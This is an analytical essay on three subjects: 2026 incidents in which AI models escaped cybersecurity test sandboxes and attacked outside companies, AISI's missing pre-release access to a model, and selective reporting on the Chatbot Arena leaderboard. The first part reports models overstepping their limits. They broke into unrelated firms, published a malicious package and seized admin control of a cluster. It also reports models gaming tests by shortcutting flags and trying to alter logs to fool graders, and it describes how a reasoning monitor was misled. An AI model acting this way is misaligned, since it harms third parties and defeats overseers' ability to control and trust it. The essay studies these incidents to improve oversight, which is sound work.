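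Anthropic told its models they had no internet access, but a test environment built by an outside firm, Irregular, had a live connection that neither company knew about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model could not reach its intended target and broke into an unrelated company instead. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

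Meta and Google also used Irregular. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta said its Muse Spark model had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration by Irregular. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May.

| Incident in 2026 | Began | Who noticed | How long until it stopped | Who could stop it | Affected party told | Public told |
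|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, Hugging Face | 8 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19 July | 11 days | OpenAI's incident responders | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Date not disclosed | September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | April at the earliest | Anthropic, 24 July | Model carried on; exact time not disclosed | Not disclosed | From 27 July | 30 July |
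| Claude Mythos 5 | April at the earliest | Anthropic, 24 July | Session timed out | Not disclosed | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic research model | April at the earliest | Anthropic, 24 July | Model stopped itself | Not disclosed | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 August |
| Google's Gemini (three companies) | May | Irregular, which told Google in late July | Model stopped itself; time not disclosed | Not disclosed | Date not disclosed | 18 September |

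OpenAI began stopping the test 11 days after the models returned to the internet. Hugging Face had cut off their access to its systems much sooner, on 13 July, about two and a half days after they entered, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the company learned of the break-ins only when it searched old records.

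### Who decides to stop

A stopping rule for a hazardous test has to name someone with the authority to stop the test. That person needs a signal to watch during the run and a way to cut off the model's access. The testers also have to preserve logs and tell anyone the test has harmed.

OpenAI had three warnings before its models reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw a model using the improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after heavy use by the models crashed the shared service, responders found that models had taken control of it. They repaired the flaw they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The models found another way onto the internet the next day.

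The people handling the July outage did not understand the importance of the message board that colleagues had seen in May. A named decision-maker would have helped only if reports of the board had reached that person. The July halt also had the wrong condition for ending, because it ended once responders had fixed one route out of the sandbox, before they had established why the models kept looking for routes.

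OpenAI has since reversed its default and now expects its security, safety and research teams to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. This rule would probably have stopped the test after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the models entered Hugging Face, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

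The rule would also have shortened the final delay. On 19 July, an alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, the models gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. A pause half an hour after the alert would have come before they gained that control.

OpenAI is also specifying who may pause a test, isolate systems and approve a restart. Anthropic's published changes do not name a person with that authority. Staff who want a test's results have a reason to let it continue, which is why many medical trials have an independent committee watch for harm.

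### Signals and switches

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping first makes sense because a false alarm interrupts only one test run, while a missed escape may harm another company.

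The choice of signal matters as much as the speed. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. Network traffic is a more reliable signal. If a test is supposed to have no internet connection, any contact with an outside address is a reason to stop it, whatever the model has written.

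OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company made the estimate after studying the incident closely, and the next failure may look different.

Shutting down a model can take longer than deciding to do it. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July but did not report until 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. The company is building tools that can halt tests by task or type of model.

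Reminding the model of its scope is a poor substitute for halting the run. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder that only the named targets were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

A model should also be able to end the test itself. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. At OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that every challenge has a solution, state which targets are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".

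### Logs and the duty to tell

With the help of AI, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 logged events in hours to reconstruct the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Anyone who runs hazardous tests could prepare for such blocks by choosing a suitable model in advance.

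Testers have to store logs where the model cannot alter them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or change their records to fool the automated graders. The models failed to alter the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors use.

Complete records also let a company correct its first explanation. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models appeared to think everything was simulated. After closer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Its first search, of about 141,000 runs, had also missed the January incident. A later search of 481 million records found no other cases as serious. METR and Redwood Research have reviewed the models' behaviour in OpenAI's incident, and METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's.

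The duty to tell those affected is most important when they have not noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face discovered its intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not detected the break-ins. Anthropic also notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it told all the relevant developers before the end of the month. This is probably how Meta and Google learned of their own incidents.

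Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, but told the public only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google argued that disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it found its mistake, and it compared the incident to a bug bounty. The comparison is weak because a company that runs a bug bounty invites strangers to look for flaws and sets the terms, and none of these three companies had invited anyone. The seven-week delay in telling the public also kept other testers from learning from the case.

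Voluntary disclosure leaves such decisions to the developer. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations.

### Which tests were suspended

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review and found signs of internet access. By 31 August, it had restarted internal and partner-run tests under the new requirements. It had also paused riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still closed.

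OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely and did not automatically allow even its less dangerous hacking tests to resume. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model involved and any models derived from it.

Neither Meta nor Google announced a suspension. Meta promised a full account of its incident (Fortune, 2026). Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures (TechCentral.ie, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*). Irregular said in early August that it had no open issues and was preparing containment guidance (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026).

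Better isolation won't prevent every incident. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Internet contact alone can't signal a problem in such a test, so the monitor has to detect when the model goes beyond its permitted targets.

### What an interrupted test can still show

A single success can prove that a model can do something, even if the tester then stops the run. OpenAI's models found and combined previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems without human direction, and that evidence holds even if the models left a task unfinished. Anthropic's incidents show less about the limits of its models' abilities, because the models used basic methods against poorly protected systems.

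An interrupted test shows much less about what a model cannot do than about what it can do. If a developer stops a test of 100 tasks when the model has finished 40 and solved 18, the final score could have been anywhere from 18 to 78. If the 40 were a random sample, 45 would be a fair estimate, give or take about 12. But when a model works on many tasks at once, it tends to finish the easy ones first, so 45 is probably too high.

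Cheating can make even the results of completed tasks unreliable. OpenAI found that most of the agents on the message board had already worked out the correct flag for their task from public code, without carrying out the intended attack. One recorded success came at 17:34 on 19 July, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs. OpenAI lists it as a solution to the intended challenge, but models had taken over part of the testing system by then. A careful tester would leave it out of the score until someone had reproduced it on a clean system.

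The incidents are also weak evidence of how often a model will behave well. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real, though the company warned that this was not a controlled comparison. When Anthropic later replayed the run from intermediate points, the model usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck.

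Google's statement that its model "acted appropriately" calls for the same caution. Gemini stopped in all three cases, but only after breaking in, and a model that stops only half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of stopping in all three.

### Why a rerun is a different test

After a developer closes the internet connection, clarifies the instructions and adds a monitor, a second run measures how the model behaves under the new conditions. This helps the developer decide whether testing can safely continue, but a good result does not invalidate the first one. The instructions alone can make a large difference. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

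The model may have changed too. OpenAI trained its research model while the message board and the unintended internet access were available, and found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. Wiping the message board in July therefore did not return the test to its original state, and the models soon built another board.

Anthropic tried to recreate the Mythos 5 incident safely, using a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. In the original incident, the model made the same claim about real systems, and a developer cannot reproduce that mistake exactly without putting real companies at risk again.

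A partial solution is to change one thing at a time. A developer could run the old and new models in a simulated copy of the original set-up, then run both again with the new instructions. If only the new instructions improve the results, the new model may be no safer than the old one. The developer should publish the interrupted result alongside the reruns, the reason for the halt and a list of the changes. Otherwise, it could use a real safety problem as an excuse to replace a bad result with a better one.

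## Models that Britain's AI Security Institute did not receive

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first letting AISI test it. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI never began a test, so it had no result to publish, and people outside Anthropic had to guess why the company had withheld the model.

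### Access by agreement

AISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model, and a company that stops sharing its models breaks no law. AISI tests models before and after release in "voluntary collaboration" with the companies that make them, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models this way.

In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would make the voluntary agreements mandatory and that he was confident Trump would not object, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. When asked about compulsory testing that July, another minister promised AI legislation, as Parallel Parliament records. The agreements were still voluntary in October 2026.

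AISI also needs a developer's consent to halt a model. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports what OpenAI and Anthropic told a parliamentary committee they would do if AISI or the intelligence agencies warned them about a dangerous model. OpenAI said it could stop deploying or training any model it controlled. Anthropic said it would take a model off the market if the evidence was convincing. Each company would judge the evidence itself, and AISI can gather little evidence about an unreleased model it has not received.

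### The September releases

As with the June models, approved partners got Mythos 5.1 and the public got Fable 5.1, a more restricted version of the same model, according to TechSpot. AISI could test Fable 5.1 as any customer could, but that version's safeguards block some of the hacking work that the institute measures. Testing Mythos 5.1 would show what an attacker could do after getting past those safeguards. In AISI's April tests, for example, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

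Anthropic didn't explain why it had left AISI out. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked it to, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises the Financial Times report. They had some reason to suspect this, because the White House was already approving developers' partner lists, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

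On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

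The request formally put AISI second in the queue, behind American testers. But if the Americans finish just before launch, AISI misses the pre-release period and has to test a model that customers are already using.

AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Either American testers had already finished testing it, or the policy was newer or less consistently applied than the official suggested. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, so AISI had not lost access to all of the most dangerous models.

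On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic refused to give AISI, but neither company had confirmed that it withheld these models. The only refusal that AISI has acknowledged concerns Mythos 5.1.

Astra also shows why outside testing is useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said at launch that the model was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others install, more often than previous OpenAI models. Both findings may be correct, since the tests differed, but AISI's gave customers a reason for caution that OpenAI's summary did not.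 AISI's report came 25 days after release, so early access for testers does not guarantee that the public will be warned before a model is released.

### De Zoete's letter

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the missing model in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, he wrote that AISI kept strong relationships with all the leading developers and still had early access to some of the most capable models. In a passage quoted by Mint, he wrote that these relationships let AISI test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

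The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the letter also said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. This makes it less likely that Anthropic was avoiding AISI's tests in particular. The EU's cybersecurity agency had also received only the older Mythos 5. But de Zoete's phrase "a range of models" doesn't show how many others AISI had missed, or whether it had chosen to skip some because they were too small an advance.

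Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained on 7 September that AISI had taken until that week to confirm his committee's July request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when the committee's MPs would be away.

### Access since October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Narayan said on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name the others. He warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

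On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the test took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. AISI plans further tests on other companies' models. It is less clear what Anthropic now shares with AISI. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* limits that later model to vetted organisations and does not mention AISI.

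Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, predicted in September that the loss of Mythos 5.1 would be followed by others, because Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal counts against this prediction for now. But the US government both removed and restored access informally, and could remove it again with another request.

### When silence counts as bad news

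Outsiders can sometimes infer a result from the fact that someone is hiding it. Two economics papers from 1981 make this argument: Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. It applies when buyers know that a seller has a result, and the seller can prove it at no cost but cannot fake a better one.

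Suppose a tester has graded 80 AI models, 20 at each of four quality levels from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each developer knows its model's grade and may publish it. Buyers value a model without a published grade at the average quality of all such models.

| Step | Developers that publish | Levels still silent | Quality buyers assume from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 |
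| First | Levels 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| Second | Levels 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 |

At first, developers at levels 3 and 4 gain by publishing because buyers undervalue their models. Once they have published, buyers expect the remaining models to have an average quality of 1.5, so developers at level 2 publish too. Only developers at level 1 stay silent, and buyers can infer their level from that silence. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI tests, a law forcing developers to publish would be unnecessary.

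Now suppose that half the models at each level were never tested, for reasons unrelated to quality, and that buyers can't tell which ones. Developers with grades of 3 or 4 still publish them. The models without published grades then include 40 untested models with an average quality of 2.5, ten tested models at level 1 and ten at level 2. Their average is about 2.17, so a developer with a grade of 2 would make its model look worse by publishing it, and no developer with a grade below 3 publishes.

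Buyers now value the worst models as if they were more than twice as good, and they take an excellent untested model for a mediocre one. Ronald Dye analysed this kind of uncertainty in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Even a small share of untested models protects the worst ones. If only one model in five were untested, developers at level 2 would publish again, but buyers would still value a level 1 model with no published result at 1.75.

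### Why the public could not interpret the gap

AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 in early September, possibly because the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold it, because there was too little time, or because Anthropic's own tests had revealed a fault that it did not want another tester to find. The last explanation was not absurd, since AISI had reported Mythos 5's unauthorised actions only a month before.

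The reported request is now by far the best explanation. But the public learned of it only because officials talked to journalists, more than three weeks after the release. A request also doesn't rule out a bad result, because a developer with something to hide would welcome an official reason not to share its model.

AISI's publications don't establish which models it has tested. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet no title in AISI's list of blog posts mentions Fable, so a model's absence from that list doesn't show that AISI never tested it.

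Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on which results are good. A high score on a hacking test attracts companies that want to find flaws in their own software, but it alarms officials who might restrict the model. A developer may therefore have reason to hide a strong result as well as a weak one. Disclosure also has a downside when the White House has asked a company not to share its model. After the June shutdown, Anthropic had good reason to avoid another dispute.

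### A public register

AISI could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing a list of major models and what happened to each. An entry would not need to include any test results, only:

- the version of the model and whether its safeguards were on;
- the dates on which AISI's access began and ended;
- whether the developer offered, refused or withdrew the model, and whether AISI tested it;
- the reason for any refusal or withdrawal, and who gave it.

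The first item matters because testing Fable 5.1 does not count as testing Mythos 5.1, even though they share an underlying model. The dates would show whether AISI had a month to test or three days.

In the example with 80 models, the register would divide the 60 without published grades into 40 that nobody tested and 20 whose grades were withheld. Buyers would value the first group at 2.5 and the second at 1.5. Developers with a grade of 2 would then publish, leaving only the worst models in that group without published grades. This would discourage selective withdrawal after a test, but a developer that expected a bad grade could still refuse to be tested. The register therefore has to distinguish a developer's refusal from a government's request.

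Some reasons would be hard to check. AISI knows when it received a model, so it can judge a claim that time ran out, but it may not be able to verify that the White House made a private request. An entry could then read "reason not given", which would still be more informative than no entry.

In January, a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google's Gemini 3. Narayan declined to say, replying that the government did not give "a running commentary" and citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

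An entry could reveal an unreleased product and its launch date to competitors. AISI could avoid this by publishing each entry on the day of release. Models cancelled after testing are harder to handle because they have no release date. AISI could list them without names after six months, which would at least let outsiders count such withdrawals.

The security concern is that a live list would show thieves which powerful models AISI could currently use. This objection is serious, since AISI said on 1 October that it still had work to do on the security of its testing. But it is a much weaker objection to publishing entries after AISI's access ends.

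The government has also broken its own rule since the Lords statement in June. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the Cabinet Office volunteered in September that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra. In October, Narayan named Gemini 4 Argon. If ministers announce the models AISI receives but decline to discuss the ones it does not, they are also disclosing selectively.

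A harder objection to answer is that a register could reduce the access it is meant to record. A developer embarrassed by an entry could stop sharing models with AISI, and naming the White House as the reason for a refusal might have made Narayan's lobbying less successful. AISI could reduce the first risk by writing the register into its agreements with every developer, so that no company was singled out, but the diplomatic risk would remain.

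Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing compulsory, because an institute that relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". Such a law could make the register complete for models on sale in Britain, but it would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model outside the United States.

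## Withdrawn results on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

A developer that withholds a model from AISI doesn't learn how it would have done in AISI's tests. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes, a developer can see a model's result before deciding whether to release the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had apparently tested 27 private versions there before it launched Llama 4. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that the ranking was influencing how people judged billions of dollars of investment.

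### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie, and only then learns the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe the method in *Chatbot Arena*. The site opened in May 2023. The organisation that runs it, now Arena, was called LMArena at the time of the dispute.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each AI model has a score R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

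P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the votes between them. A model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%. Arena's software finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes, so it can compare two models that have never been paired if both have been paired with some of the same opponents.

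Every score contains random error, because other visitors with other questions would have voted differently. Singh and colleagues put the typical size of this error, called the standard error, at about 347/√n points after n votes between evenly matched models, which is 10 points after 1,200 votes and about 6 points after 3,000.

### The 27 private variants

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in unusually few battles. Their records covered two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, but the data LMArena released left out private tests. So from January to March 2025, they ran a script that entered 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. LMArena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so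 this should not have affected the ratings.

The script found 64 private models that the researchers could match to a developer. On the main leaderboard, 27 appeared to be Meta's, ten Google's and seven Amazon's. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

A model's statement about its own identity is imperfect evidence. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems said they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them. Two of Nvidia's models were built on Meta's Llama, and a similar model that disclosed less about itself could have been mistaken for one of Meta's. Of the 27 attributions to Meta, four depend on only one or two replies, although the best-documented variant identified itself 73 times. The count is probably about right, and LMArena's published reply does not dispute it. The abstract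 of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the number but refers to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* let a developer withdraw an unreleased model at any time without giving a reason. LMArena sent the results to the developer privately and listed only publicly available models on the leaderboard. The rules therefore allowed a developer to test 27 variants, release the one with the highest score and leave the other 26 scores unpublished. Outsiders could not tell whether a variant had failed or had never existed, as with the models AISI did not receive.

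Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the version that Meta had released.

### Simulations and a live experiment

To estimate how much a developer gains by choosing its best-scoring variant, Singh and colleagues simulated batches of variants whose scores follow a bell curve centred on 1,200, then averaged the best score from each batch. The paper's main text gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but an appendix gives 50 points from 20 variants for the same chart. These figures cannot both be right, because the first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second requires about 27.

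In another simulation, a weaker family of models with several private entries overtook a stronger family with one. The stronger family's developer did not know that it could enter more than once.

The researchers also tried the strategy on the real site. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them, a gap that can only be due to chance. They then entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on different in-house tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though this gap may include a real difference in quality.

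### The arithmetic of keeping the best score

Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. This score will tend to be too high because the developer is choosing the luckiest variant. If each score is correct on average, with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of ten scores will be 15 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 will be 20 points too high.

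A published margin of error does not correct for reporting only the best of several scores. A 95% confidence interval here extends about 20 points on either side of the score. For a single test, the whole interval lies above the true score only 2.5% of the time. For the best of 27 tests, it does about half the time.

Now suppose the variants differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use in one of their examples. The random error is the same as before.

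| Variants tested | Equal variants: average error in best score | Equal variants: chance that the interval is entirely too high | Differing variants: real gain over the average variant | Differing variants: average error in best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +8 | 7% | +15 | +4 |
| 10 | +15 | 22% | +28 | +7 |
| 27 | +20 | 50% | +36 | +9 |

With 27 variants of differing quality, the best score is about 45 points above the family's average, and 36 of those points reflect a real difference in quality. The published score is also more accurate than it would be if the variants were equally good, because quality affects which variant wins more than luck does.

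Both calculations assume that the developer chooses a variant by Arena score alone. A company that also considers cost, safety and coding ability will sometimes release a variant that did not score highest, which reduces the exaggeration. Errors that all the variants share, such as an inaccurate rating for a common opponent, do not add to the exaggeration.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* defends pre-release testing on the grounds that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Developers usually finish training with several candidates, and strangers' votes are a sensible way to choose among them. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note of LMArena's objections to the simulation, adds that the researchers did not separate real differences between variants from random error in their scores. This criticism is fair, since most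 of what looks like cheating in the last example is a developer finding a model that voters prefer.

LMArena is also right to dispute the 100-point gain, which came from the spread the researchers assumed rather than from measurements. For identical variants, LMArena's simulation produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 18 points for the same case, and an exact calculation on the researchers' assumptions gives 14. The two sides therefore nearly agree about the effect of luck alone.

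LMArena's answer to the live experiment is weaker. It points out that the scores of the two identical models had margins of about 20 and 27 points, so their ranges overlapped. If these are 95% margins, identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a third of the time. But the researchers were complaining about this, because a developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from a difference due to chance.

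The evidence of favouritism is mixed. LMArena said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any developer test as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow everyone to test several variants, so a small laboratory that read the existing rules in early 2025 could easily have missed that this was allowed.

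The complaint about secrecy is the strongest. In its first response, LMArena stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. As Willison objected, a company could still look at dozens of scores before deciding which model to release. He asked for a note beside each top entry giving the number of variants tested and all their scores.

### Pleasing the voters

Even a real gain in votes may not mean that a model has improved in other ways. OpenAI learned this from its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which did well in a live trial because users liked being flattered. Choosing among 27 variants by popularity carries the same risk.

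Private testing also gives developers training data. A developer that runs its own model for the site sees every question visitors send to that model, so each extra variant brings in more questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models had received about 30% between them. About 7% of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

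The researchers tested the value of this data by training three copies of a small model. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from the site. The copy trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but did slightly worse than the first on MMLU, a general knowledge test. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge rather than human votes, so doubling the win rate there does not predict the same gain on the leaderboard. That is true, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on Arena-style questions without becoming more knowledgeable.

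Removals by the operators can distort a ranking too. In early 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the mix of questions changed. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order of the four, because the software still used that model's results from the earlier mix of questions.

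### The rules in 2026

LMArena began publishing a list of retired models in June 2025. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added a "preliminary" tag in September 2025 for models that had been tested anonymously. The tag stays until a model has received enough votes after its public release. This tag is broader and more vaguely defined than the one LMArena had promised in the spring, which was for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel and would last for 2,000 fresh votes.

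The tag is useful, but Arena does not say whether it discards the earlier votes when it removes the tag. If it keeps them, some of the error remains. For a score that is 20 points too high after 1,200 private votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes would reduce the average error only to about 7.5 points, while using the fresh votes alone would eliminate it. Arena is able to exclude earlier votes. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since 1 July, the day the model returned from its halt with a stricter classifier.

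Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, forbids developers from withdrawing a public model once testing has begun. Arena will not pause or end the test, and it publishes the score on completion. A developer can still withdraw an unreleased model and can test several variants. The ban on withdrawal therefore starts only after a developer has used its private results to choose what to release. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the same rules.

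Other rules address what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score before its public launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must make the model generally available within two weeks of the score and keep it accessible for at least 30 days. If the developer breaks these conditions, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested.

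Arena also shows uncertainty better now, giving each model a "rank spread" of the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals allow. Since May 2026, it has also counted votes from some ordinary chats that it turns into battles. More votes mean smaller errors, so there is less to gain from repeated tries. But a rank spread is calculated around the published score, so if that score is the luckiest of 27 tries, the spread is too favourable as well.

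In mid-2025, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce it. Under its current policy, Arena now promises to share only a fraction of the data. Arena also sells evaluations to AI laboratories, according to its *FAQ*, so it could lose customers if its rules annoy large developers.

### Four possible rules

Singh and colleagues want Arena to keep every tested variant's score permanently visible, limit the number of private variants, and disclose how many each developer tested. LMArena prefers to address the problem by collecting new votes. The table shows how each rule would apply to 27 equally good variants.

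| Rule | Average error left in the top score | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No removal after testing starts | 20 points, but readers can see the other 26 scores | Failed experiments become public |
| Publish the number of attempts | 20 points, but readers can allow for it | Competitors learn a little about its methods |
| Final score from fresh votes only | None | The official score comes later |
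| At most three entries | 8 points | Fewer chances to find a better model |

A ban on withdrawing results would do the most for openness, but it would also discourage useful experiments. A developer might test whether shorter answers annoy people, and a published low score for one variant could mislead customers about the finished product. Some companies would move such tests to paid panels, where outsiders would not see the results. Arena could soften the rule by publishing the scores under code names, and only after the developer has released a model from that family.

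The number of attempts is easy to publish, but readers also need the scores to judge how much of a high score is luck. If 27 scores each have a standard error of 10 points and their standard deviation is also about 10, the variants are probably equally good, and the best score is about 20 points too high. If the standard deviation is 22, most of the winner's lead is real. The count could also be incomplete, since a developer can run further tests elsewhere.

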